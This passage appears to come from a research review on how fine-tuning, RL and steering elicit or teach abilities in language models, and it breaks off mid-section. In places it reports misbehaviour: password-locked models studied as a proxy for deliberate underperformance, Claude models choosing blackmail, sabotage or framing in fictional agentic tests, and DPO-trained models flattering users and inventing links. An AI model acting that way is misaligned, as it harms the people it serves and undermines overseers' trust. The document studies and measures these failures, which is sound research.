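Where the model already succeeds often, reinforcement learning can work with a tiny update. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised the GSM8K accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% by training 13 parameters with reinforcement learning. SFT with 13 parameters reached only 83%. They suggest that in SFT the update has to store every detail of a demonstration, relevant or not, while in reinforcement learning the reward indicates what matters for success.

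That gain may be smaller than it looks, because another comparison in the same paper lists the untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K. From that baseline, the gain would be less than 4 points. The average over six mathematics benchmarks is more convincing. It rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when training changed 13 parameters, and to 55.2% when training changed the whole model. Llama models needed larger updates, and the experiments covered only mathematics.

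### From artificial locks to real defaults

The effect of preference tuning is more complicated than that of a password lock, which gives a model one simple rule. Tuning shifts the odds of many responses by different amounts, and the shift can depend on the topic, the wording and the length of the answer, so no single phrase restores the old behaviour.

Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why natural cases could be harder. They had trained their models to perform well with the password, so the hidden ability was recent and well practised, while a natural one may be less accessible. Their locked models also imitated a weak model that was trying to do the task, so reinforcement learning had some successes to build on. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore consider their results less informative about accidental failures than about deliberate underperformance.

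In the task with chains of functions, small models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models that acquired the lock through later fine-tuning. Preference tuning also comes late in training, so in this respect it resembles the easier case.

Natural defaults can be easier to overcome in another way, because nobody designed them to resist prompts. A plain instruction is enough to make many models ask a question or notice an ambiguity. It is often harder to get them to judge when a question is needed. A locked model should always give the better answer, so one demonstration can show it what to do. But a model that learns from one demonstration to ask about a missing destination may start asking when nothing is missing.

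The ranking of methods in *The Elicitation Game* may not carry over to defaults left by preference tuning. Steering failed on the paper's locked models, but removing a single direction had a large effect on Gemma's tendency to deny injected concepts. An evaluator facing an unfamiliar default has reason to try several methods, starting with those that leave the model unchanged.

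## Did fine-tuning reveal the ability or teach it?

Suppose a model asks for the destination in 5% of trip requests that omit it, and in 80% after fine-tuning on 100 example conversations. It may have had this ability before fine-tuning, or it may have learned it from the examples. Either explanation fits the scores, so an evaluator needs other evidence to tell which is right. The difference matters for safety because people with very little data or computing power may be able to bring out an ability the model already has, while teaching a new one takes more of both.

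### What a model can reach

A language model gives almost any text some probability above zero, so in a strict sense it can produce nearly every behaviour. Li and Liu use the term "accessible support" for only the behaviours it can produce within a finite budget for sampling, search and training. Training that makes some of these behaviours more likely is elicitation, while training that makes new behaviours accessible is what they call capability creation.

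They describe the possible behaviours as a landscape. Behaviours in a basin appear reliably under ordinary sampling. Behaviours in a tail are rare in a single attempt but turn up in a large enough sample. Behaviours behind a barrier require a series of unlikely steps. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, only one attempt in ten billion will succeed. But if a checker could confirm each step before the model moved on, the model would need only about 100 single-step tries on average. Behaviours beyond the barriers have zero probability, which the KL-regularised solution cannot increase.

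An ability that appears only in the tail of a model's output distribution can look like a missing one. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), researchers trained small models from scratch on multiplication problems, with intermediate steps included in only some of the examples, such as 10% or 25%. When the models gave their most likely output, their accuracy was close to zero, but reinforcement learning raised it to 100%. The training data had included the method from the start, but someone who saw only those two scores might conclude that reinforcement learning had taught the models to multiply.

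The limit of a model's accessible support depends on how many attempts the evaluator can make. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of appearing in 100 attempts and is almost certain to appear in 100,000. If fine-tuning makes it common, an evaluator limited to 100 attempts would probably call this creation, while one who could make 100,000 would call it elicitation. Li and Liu accept that the boundary moves in this way and do not propose a single method for measuring it. Their paper is a conceptual argument, not an experiment.

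They also warn against using the type of training to judge whether an ability was revealed or taught. SFT can teach a model something new if the demonstrations come from a stronger model or extensive search, while reinforcement learning that stays close to the reference model may only make existing behaviours more frequent.

### Counting the bits that training adds

Another approach is to measure how much the model had to learn. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) does this with excess description length (EDL). EDL uses the model's loss on the correct answer, which in bits is −log₂ of the probability the model gives that answer. The loss is 2 bits when the probability is 25% and about 0.3 bits when it is 81%.

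To calculate EDL, a researcher records the loss on each training example just before the model learns from it, and adds up these losses over the first pass through the data. Once training is complete, including any further passes, the researcher measures the average loss on new examples. The last step is to multiply this test loss by the number of training examples and subtract the result from the sum:

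EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

Here ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) is the loss on example i before the model learns from it, n is the number of examples, and L_test(θ*) is the test loss of the final model. The sum measures how much information the answers contained for the model as it learned from one example after another. The second term is the final model's expected total loss on n new examples. The difference is the information the model absorbed from the training data and can use on new examples.

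In two hypothetical fine-tuning runs of 100 examples each, the loss starts at 2.0 bits and ends at 0.3, which is also the final test loss.

| | Fast run | Slow run |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the first example | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Loss on the second example | 0.4 | 1.98 |
| Loss on the other 98 | 0.3 each | Falls evenly to 0.3 |
| Sum of the losses | 31.8 | 115 |
| 100 × final test loss | 30 | 30 |
| EDL | 1.8 bits | 85 bits |

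The two models improved by the same amount, but the slow run absorbed about 47 times as much information. In the fast run, nearly all the improvement came from the first example. One short answer can show a model which of its existing skills to use, though it can't contain a whole skill. For instance, if a model assigns equal probability to eight readings of a task, and each would lead to a different answer, one correct answer provides log₂ 8 = 3 bits, enough to identify the right reading. The fast run therefore suggests elicitation. In the slow run, every example still added information, which is more typical of teaching.

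Donoway and colleagues also expect EDL per example to change differently as the training set grows. To illustrate teaching, they imagine a task made up of K separate concepts, where the model learns each concept the first time it sees an example of it. If knowing a concept saves Δ bits on every example that uses it, then

EDL / n = Δ · (K/n) · [1 − (1 + n/K) · e^(−n/K)]

The table shows this formula's results for a task with 100 concepts that save 1 bit each. For comparison, it includes the fast run extended to the same numbers of examples, with its total fixed at 1.8 bits.

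| Training examples | EDL per example, teaching | EDL per example, elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.018 |
| 179 | 0.30 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

The figure falls from the start when fine-tuning elicits an ability the model already has, but when fine-tuning teaches a new one, the figure rises until the model has seen most of the concepts, then falls as further examples repeat what it knows.

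### Do real models show these patterns?

The companion paper, *Bits That Count*, tested the theory on Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and the smaller TinyStories-1B. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. Across models and tasks, according to Donoway and colleagues, EDL per token fell steadily with more data when fine-tuning elicited an ability, but rose at first when it taught one.

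In the most convincing experiment, the researchers first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator symbol, and then measured how much information it needed for a related task. The earlier training lowered the information thresholds by a factor of about 10 to 100 and switched the task from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern. Because the researchers had taught the skill themselves, they did not have to guess whether the model had it.

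The experiments also tested how much information a small update can hold. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters, called an adapter. LoRA performed much worse than full fine-tuning once EDL exceeded about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter in elicitation, or more than 1 bit per parameter in teaching. For an adapter with a million parameters, the limits would be roughly 10,000 to 100,000 bits for elicitation and more than a million bits for teaching.

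Running out of storage probably does not explain the lower limit. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that full fine-tuning can store about 3.95 bits per parameter when the data are random. Adapters may hold less, but they would have to hold far less for 0.1 bits per parameter to fill them. Donoway and colleagues say the reason for the thresholds is still an open question.

So far, the theory covers only supervised fine-tuning, and Donoway and colleagues say that reinforcement learning and preference optimisation will need further work. EDL can therefore show what supervised fine-tuning adds to a preference-tuned model, but not yet what the preference tuning itself added.

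A second measure, which does not depend on one training method, gives similar results. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) look for the shortest computer program that gets a given model to a given score. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or an adapter, and their compressed size counts toward its length. The size of the model itself does not count.

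Before adaptation, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised OLMo3-32B's score to 72.2%. A 3,992-bit program raised OLMo3-7B's score on a standard measure of English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4. Neither program is long enough to contain much mathematics or French.

The pretrained OLMo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, while the post-trained version gained little from programs longer than about 10,000 bits. Post-training had included GSM8K's training data, which may explain some of the difference. The measured lengths are upper limits, because shorter programs may exist. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled length at which adaptation stops being superficial, so they report the whole trade-off between length and performance.

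### How the count can mislead

A model may improve quickly because it has learned the format of the answers. If every example begins with "The answer is", the first few will teach the model to write those words, and the loss will drop sharply before the model has learned anything about the task. With a small dataset, this could make teaching look like elicitation. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer, or teaching the format separately beforehand.

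A new skill can also produce a low total EDL if it applies to few inputs. If a model learns a rule that saves 1 bit on vague requests, and these make up 2% of the data, the average saving is only 0.02 bits per example, even if the rule is entirely new to the model. A researcher interested in clarifying questions should therefore calculate EDL on vague requests separately.

Memorising the training answers should not raise EDL, because the researcher records each loss before the model trains on that answer, and then tests the model on new examples. This no longer holds if the same problems appear more than once in the training data, or in both the training data and the test.

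Training for too long lowers EDL. Suppose the slow run continued for many more passes, until the model had memorised its examples and the test loss had risen from 0.3 to 1.0. The sum from the first pass would still be 115, but EDL would fall from 85 bits to 15, and a skill the model had learned from scratch would look much more like one it already had. In the fast run, EDL would be about −68 bits. A negative result suggests that training has made the model worse at predicting new examples. Stopping training at the best score on held-out data avoids this.

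A very low learning rate might also make a model's loss fall as gradually as in the slow run, even if the model already had the skill. EDL is therefore most useful for comparing runs that use the same training procedure, and a single value, such as 85 bits, does not prove that a model learned something new.

### Starting from a model that lacks the ability

One control is to give the same training to a model known to lack the ability. If it improves just as much, the training is enough to teach the ability, and the original result is no evidence of a hidden ability.

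In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) built such models for a simple task with strings of five digits. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. The test problems combined two to four operations and always used both kinds. Qu gave three small models different supervised training, followed by the same reinforcement learning. The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded before and after reinforcement learning.

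| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Moving, then 300 combined problems | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| Moving and adding, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Both separately, then 100 combined problems | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| Both separately, then 300 combined problems | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

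Models that had never learned to add did not improve, so this reinforcement learning could not teach the missing operation by itself. The two Qwen models knew both operations but did not improve either, because they never produced a correct combination for the training to reward.

Gemma's 47.6% is harder to classify. Before reinforcement learning, Gemma failed all 150 test problems, with 64 attempts at each, but Qu found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Gemma could therefore already combine the operations, but it succeeded too rarely for the test to detect it. The 9,600 failures on the test problems would normally suggest that the ability was absent, but they were not enough to show this.

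Testing each skill in isolation can also mislead. The models that had learned addition only through combined problems almost never added correctly when addition was the whole task, but they sometimes did so as part of a longer solution. An evaluator who relied on the isolated test would have concluded that later training taught them to add.

A model with random parameters is another useful control, because it has no abilities to elicit. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues adapted a randomly initialised OLMo3-7B, it scored 1.1% on GSM8K, a mathematics test, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained version, so the adaptation data alone were not enough to teach the mathematics. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the random model scored 26.6% and the pretrained one 68.5%, so adaptation without pretraining was enough to reach more than a third of the pretrained model's score.

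Password-locked models provide the opposite control, because researchers know that the ability is present. If an elicitation method fails on them, its failure on another model does not show that the other model lacks the ability.

### Shuffled answers and random rewards

In a second control, researchers shuffle the correct answers among the training examples, so the model sees the same answers in the same format but can't learn which answer belongs to which question. Shuffling brought EDL close to zero in Donoway and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that the original values reflected something real about the tasks.

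For clarifying questions, shuffling the responses among the requests could separate asking more often from knowing when to ask. Suppose half of the training requests are vague, and the examples respond to those with a question and to the rest with an answer. A model that asks 2% of the time, whatever the request, gives the right choice a probability of 2% on vague requests and 98% on clear ones, so its average loss on the choice is about 2.8 bits. With the responses shuffled, it can still learn to ask half the time, which lowers the loss to 1 bit. To lower it further, the model has to learn which requests need a question, and it can learn this only from the unshuffled data. The shuffled run would have a positive EDL, which would measure the change in how often the model asks.

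Random rewards play a similar role in reinforcement learning. They contain no information about which answers are correct, so any improvement must have another source. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 set of mathematics problems by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

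Qwen may have been recalling answers, so this may be weaker evidence of a hidden mathematical ability than it looks. When researchers gave the model 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for only 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) concludes that the gains came mainly from memorised problems, because only correct rewards produced consistent gains on a new benchmark that the model could not have seen.

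Memorisation may not be the whole explanation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found a small improvement on another benchmark, LiveMathBench, where the model showed no sign of having memorised the answers. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The paper attributes this to latent abilities, such as setting out solutions in a more standard way. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, partly because some models outside the Qwen family also improved with random rewards.

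### Testing problems the training did not cover

If training on one kind of problem improves performance on very different kinds, the examples probably did not teach all of those skills. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on a single, carefully chosen mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. One mathematics problem cannot teach a model much biology, so the model must already have had most of the knowledge.

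The training could still have elicited something quite basic. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found that training on one geometry problem often improved algebra and number theory, and linked part of the effect to better formatting. It also found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved by 27% on MATH-500 when researchers rewarded it only for varied output, without checking answers. Testing on other subjects therefore does not replace controls for format.

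Transfer also depends on the pretraining data. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that training on other subjects easily improved performance in mathematics, programming and science, which are all common in pretraining data. To improve at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables, the models needed training examples from those areas, which suggests that they had to learn more of those skills.

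To apply this test to the trip request, a researcher could fine-tune a model only on requests with a missing destination, then test it on clear requests and on requests with other gaps, such as a missing budget or an unspecified file format. If the model asked about the new gaps and answered the clear requests directly, the examples could not have taught it each case separately. They might still have taught it a general habit of checking for missing information, so the researcher would also need to give the same training to a model known to lack that habit.

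## Why do fine-tuning and steering sometimes fail to change the default?

Getting a model to ask for a missing destination once shows that it can ask. Making it ask by default is harder, because it then has to ask on ordinary requests with missing details, including kinds the developer never tried, without a cue in the prompt. It also has to keep answering clear requests directly and retain its other abilities.

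Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, tried to make Mistral-7B-Instruct answer in fewer than 50 words, down from an average of 303. They either put an instruction in the prompt or taught the model a new word, "~short", and added "Give me a ~short answer" to each request. Neither method changes the default, since the model goes back to long answers when the user leaves out the added words. Only their fine-tuned version was meant to give short answers to unmodified requests.

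They scored each method by how far it moved the model towards the training examples, which averaged 41.2 words:

gap closed = (303.1 − new length) / (303.1 − 41.2)

| Method | Length in words | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 54.7 (mean) | 94.8% |
| New word in the prompt | 53.0 (mean) | 95.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 75.5 (median) | 86.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 346.3 (mean) | −16.5% |

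The fine-tuned model's median answer was much shorter than before, but its average answer was longer, because it sometimes repeated the same sentences until it hit the 2,000-token limit. If a normal answer had 75 words and a repetitive one had 1,500, about one answer in five would have to be repetitive to produce that average. A developer who checked only the median would have missed the problem. Park and colleagues used the same training settings for fine-tuning as for the new word and did not look for better ones, so the result does not show that fine-tuning is generally the worse method.

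### Training that works only on similar prompts

Some training changes a model's behaviour on prompts like the training examples and hardly anywhere else. This shows up in tests as a large improvement on new prompts of the same kind, but little or none on prompts that differ in setting or subject.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's experience with this problem. In the tests, Claude had a goal, tools and a fictional chance to reach the goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, took the unethical option 22% of the time. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar dilemmas in which the assistant always behaved well only reduced the rate to 15%.

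They then generated new transcripts with an extra instruction that encouraged the assistant to think about its values, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant still behaved well in every transcript, but it more often explained why. Training on the best of these datasets reduced the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

In a very different dataset, a user faced the ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, with no tools involved. Training on three million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The model trained on advice also did better on a separate automated audit of its behaviour, whereas training on test-like dilemmas had improved the test scores without a similar improvement on the audit.

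The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had revised each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should act and why. Training on the unrevised advice left the misbehaviour rate at 19%. The revision could have improved the responses in ways other than giving reasons, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reasons.

Released models showed a similar pattern. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the test-like dilemmas, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the dilemmas. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

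Some fixes do generalize, though. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in multi-turn audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, which may have discouraged narrow fixes. However, all ten failures already had good public tests, which many unwanted defaults lack.

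### When the old default returns

A new default can hold in familiar settings but fail in others. Nearly all of the data Anthropic used to train the Claude 4 models against harmful behaviour consisted of ordinary chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that in situations this training did not cover, the models fell back on what pretraining text about AI, much of it science fiction, suggested an AI would do.

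Two findings support this explanation. Misbehaviour was significantly more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, even though it faced the same decision. The researchers also trained a base model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

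An evaluator can find this kind of failure by keeping the decision the same and changing the context, such as the assistant's name, the system prompt or the available tools. Similar variety helps in training. When Anthropic added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to its chat-based training, scores on the dilemmas improved faster, even though the tools were of no use for the requests.

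The old default can also return late in a conversation that began well. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, give a simple model of why context has this power. Suppose text comes in several kinds, f, and the model has to infer the kind from what it has read so far. Its prediction for the next token is then

p(next token | context) = Σ p(next token | context, f) · p(f | context)

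The sum is over the kinds of text. The model infers f from the context, so anyone who writes part of the context can shift the prediction.

The same reasoning applies to clarifying questions if f stands for a manner of responding. Suppose a fine-tuned model starts each conversation with a 95% weight on asking when details are missing and a 5% weight on answering regardless. Suppose also that a direct answer to a vague request is three times as likely under the second manner as under the first. Each such answer earlier in the conversation triples the odds of the second manner, so its weight rises from 5% to 14% after one turn, 32% after two and 59% after three. A real model may not contain two separate manners, but the example shows how a few lapses could undo a default that looks secure on the first turn. Evaluators should therefore report results by turn and include conversations that already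 contain the old behaviour.

### Style without the skill

Training can also teach a model only the surface form of a behaviour. *Predictive Data Debugging*, a research post from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a model tuned with DPO on Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs. The tuned model gave many more links when users asked for resources on sensitive topics, but nearly all of them were invented. Counting the links would have shown an improvement, so finding the failure required opening them.

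Clarifying questions could go wrong in the same way. A model might learn to end each itinerary with "Would you like me to change anything?", and so ask more questions without finding out where the user wants to go. A better test than counting questions would be to answer the question and check whether the final itinerary improves.

A model may also learn a skill but tie it to one style of answering. In small, preliminary experiments, researchers trained gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, on two tasks at once, each with a different answer style, such as bold for one and plain text for the other. They then tested each task in the other task's style and measured how much performance fell.

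The tasks were chess puzzles, questions about events in 2024, and a puzzle that required looking up and subtracting two numbers. On the number puzzle and the news questions, skills carried over almost completely between bold and plain text, and between hedged and confident answers. But when the model had learned to answer the news questions with written reasoning, it got worse at answering them without reasoning as training went on. In chess, performance dropped substantially even when the only change was between bold and plain text.

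The model often failed to switch its manner of answering when asked, so some comparisons had to stop early. Chess also differed from the other tasks in ways besides difficulty, such as answer length. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning to teach largely new skills, and an ability from pretraining might carry over more easily. Still, they suggest that a model trained to notice missing details while reasoning in writing may not notice them when it answers immediately. If most users get immediate answers, the training has not changed the default.

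### What steering costs

Steering can produce the intended behaviour while damaging the rest of the answer. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) measured both effects on 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Two Llama models reasoned through each question in one of 14 manners, such as humorous, concise or misleading. The researchers requested the manner in the prompt, induced it with Goodfire's Auto Steer, or did both. Auto Steer converts a description of the manner into changes to the model's internal features. A language model then scored each response out of 5 for how well it showed the manner and out of 5 for coherence.

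| Model and measure | No request | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, intended manner | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Llama 8B, coherence | 4.57 | 4.62 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| Llama 8B, correct answers | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B, intended manner | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| Llama 70B, coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| Llama 70B, correct answers | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

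Auto Steer changed the models' manner more than prompting did, but it lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the larger model's by 13.5. Prompting had only a small effect on manner but did not measurably reduce accuracy. The loss from steering varied with the behaviour. The smaller model's accuracy was 60.8% when steered to be concise but 24.7%, about chance on four-option questions, when steered to be educational.

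Some of this loss may not be lost knowledge, because Sprejer and colleagues marked responses wrong if they lacked the required answer tag, and these responses were often incoherent. They tested only one steering tool, so a more carefully chosen intervention might do less harm. Even so, an evaluator who measured only the intended manner would have ranked Auto Steer above prompting on both models.

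### Starting from the tuned model or its base

If preference tuning left the unwanted default, a developer might avoid some of its influence by training the base model instead. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, tested a way to do this without giving up the finished assistant. They fine-tune the base model, calculate how much each parameter changed, and add those changes to the tuned model:

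new tuned model = tuned model + (fine-tuned base model − base model)

The addition is possible because the two models have the same structure and nearly the same parameters. Wu and colleagues measured a difference of only 0.016 between the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale where 0 means identical. They then fine-tuned several models on 2,000 examples and averaged the scores on 19 benchmarks of mathematics, programming and knowledge.

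| Model | Before fine-tuning | Tuned model trained directly | Changes transferred from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 68.0 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 70.6 | 69.2 | 71.5 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 74.6 | 73.4 | 75.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 74.5 | 74.8 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.8 | 56.0 | 56.2 |

Direct training made all three Qwen-3 models worse, while the transferred changes made them better. For the last two models, the choice of starting point hardly mattered. DPO had similar results on Llama-3.1-8B. With the larger of two adapters, direct DPO lowered the average from 54.77 to 54.62, while applying DPO to the base model and transferring the changes raised it to 55.39.

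Wu and colleagues suggest that existing instruction-following habits interfere with new learning. When they trained the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, the tuned version started with a 22.6% higher loss and gradients 3.25 times as large. Its gradients then shrank quickly, and it finished with a 2.4% higher loss than the base version. This fits their explanation, but a tuned model might also start with a higher loss because the training answers differ from its usual style.

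These benchmarks measure ability, so the gains do not show that the method changes a default. The method may even preserve the old default, since the finished model keeps all the changes that preference tuning made to the assistant. A researcher could test this by training one model each way on clarifying questions and comparing how often each model asks them without being prompted to.

Other work confirms that parameter changes can move between closely related models. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues took the changes that had turned Llama 3.0 8B into an assistant and added them to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Without further training, accuracy on IFEval rose by 46.9% and surpassed that of Meta's own Llama 3.1 assistant. So a whole set of assistant habits can carry over, presumably including unwanted ones. In *Improving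 Instruct Models for Free*, Irsoy, Cheng and colleagues study a compromise between the two starting points. They scale down the changes from instruction tuning, out of concern that the full changes can make a model forget knowledge or become too conversational.

### Predicting what preference data will teach

Preventing an unwanted default may be easier than removing one. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), the full paper behind Goodfire's post, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues predict what DPO will amplify by examining the preference data before training. They run both responses in each pair through the model and record which internal features become active. They then group related features and sort the pairs by topic.

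For each pair, a feature scores +1 if it is active only in the preferred response, −1 if it is active only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. The prediction for a topic is the average score there minus the average in the rest of the data:

Δ = average score within the topic − average score elsewhere

Suppose a feature for clarifying questions is active only in the preferred response in 5% of travel pairs, and only in the rejected response in 15%. Its average score on travel pairs is then −0.10. If its average elsewhere is −0.02, the difference Δ is −0.08, a sign that the travel data discourage questions more than the rest of the dataset does. Subtracting the average elsewhere matters because preferred responses are often longer, which makes many features seem to be preferred across the whole dataset.

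To check the predictions, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci and compared its responses before and after DPO. Predictions for broad features closely matched the observed changes (R² = 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit). Predictions about how the model would respond to particular kinds of prompt were less accurate (R² = 0.58). Many of these kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1% of the data (260 pairs), which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

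The method revealed problems that ordinary tests could miss. Some preferred responses complied with harmful requests presented as fiction, and models trained on Dolci refused fewer harmful requests. General tests of sycophancy showed little change, but the model had begun to flatter users who asked nonsensical questions about physics.

### Changing the lesson before the model learns it

Once developers know what the data would teach, they can try to block part of it. Tie training does this by adding pairs, while Bhalla and colleagues tested four other methods. They removed examples or tokens that carried the unwanted trait, steered the model during training, or added a prompt that asked for the trait during training and left it out afterwards. They also subtracted a measure of the trait from the reward:

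r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · s(x, y)

Here s measures how strongly the response shows the trait, and λ sets the size of the correction. A negative λ rewards the trait instead. The methods share the idea that training pushes the model less toward a trait when something else already accounts for it.

Correcting the reward gave the most consistent results for safety. Across models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, it generally raised refusals of harmful requests without a matching rise in refusals of harmless ones. Adding a prompt brought no consistent benefit. That method also depends on skills lasting after the prompt is removed, and the experiments with chess and bold text suggest they may not always last.

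Steering during training could backfire. When the researchers steered the preferred responses towards refusal, the trained model became less sensitive to the steering vector, as if training had compensated for it. Steering the rejected responses towards refusal worked better. The data sometimes labelled refusals as the worse response, and because the vector already supplied the refusal, the model had less need to learn to avoid refusing.

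Traits that occur together were hard to separate. Attempts to reduce only bold text usually also changed the use of emojis, tables and other formatting. The researchers also tried to suppress four habits tied to particular prompts, including the physics flattery and the invented links. Their best interventions reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant.

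One of the four was a strange genre of fan fiction. The researchers filtered matching examples out of the preference data, but DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They found many more similar examples in the earlier SFT data. Other preference pairs that rewarded fan fiction in general may have strengthened what the model had already learned in SFT. Cleaning the preference data is therefore not always enough, because the behavior may come from an earlier stage of training.

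### Building control into pretraining

Castillo and colleagues intervene even earlier, during pretraining. Their 3-billion-parameter model, MANCELLE-3B, learns to take directions through a channel separate from the text. Software divides each training document into short segments and labels each one with features that describe its content, drawn from a list of 844. A separate part of the network reads the labels for the coming segment and passes them to the part that writes text. The text-writing part sends nothing back, so words in a conversation cannot alter directions already in the channel.

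The researchers also spliced segments together during pretraining, which made the preceding text a less reliable guide and the labels more useful. The channel directly supplies f from the earlier equation, so the model no longer has to infer it from context.

Steering had a stronger effect on MANCELLE-3B than prompts or activation changes had on comparable open models, and its output remained fluent. The steering also kept working under hostile prompts that overcame the other methods. Compared with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, MANCELLE-3B's steering was competitive and much more robust, though it was trained on less than 5% as many tokens. A 400-million-parameter version outperformed a conventional model of the same size trained in the same way, which suggests that the design made a difference.

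The channel alone does not fix the default. In ordinary use, the model predicts its own labels for the next segment from the text so far, so the context can still shape its behavior unless someone sets the channel deliberately. The model received only SFT after pretraining, so it is still untested whether such a channel would keep its influence through preference tuning.

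## What tests would detect an ability that is present but not selected?

A test for an unused ability compares the same model under several conditions, because any one score has more than one explanation. The evaluator defines the behaviour, measures how often it appears by default, tries prompts that might bring it out, and tests any earlier checkpoints that are available. Finally, the evaluator fine-tunes the model on a few demonstrations and gives a control model the same training.

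The example is again clarifying questions, tested on 300 ambiguous requests and 300 clear ones. The results for these requests are invented.

### When a question is the right response

Test requests should come from the setting that matters to the evaluator, because asking for clarification is right in some settings and wrong in others. In its guidelines for eliciting abilities, METR (2024), a research organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, lists trying to ask a human for clarification as a typical failure when no human is available to answer. In a chat, the user can reply, so the developer may want the model to ask.

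For this test, a request is ambiguous if it has at least two plausible readings that call for different answers. A good way to build the test set is to pair similar requests, such as "Can you plan a 3-day trip for me?" and "Can you plan a 3-day trip to Lisbon for me?" The two requests share a topic and differ little in length, so the model can't do well just by asking a clarifying question about every trip.

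On an ambiguous request, the model succeeds if it asks about the missing detail before answering. A closing question, such as "Would you like me to change anything?" at the end of an itinerary, doesn't count. On a clear request, the model succeeds if it answers without asking.

A test of whether a model asks for clarification when it should needs clear requests as well as ambiguous ones, because otherwise a model that always asked would get a perfect score. The main measure is the rate of asking on ambiguous requests minus the rate on clear ones, much as tests of introspection subtract false positives from detections.

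### Measuring the default, then trying prompts

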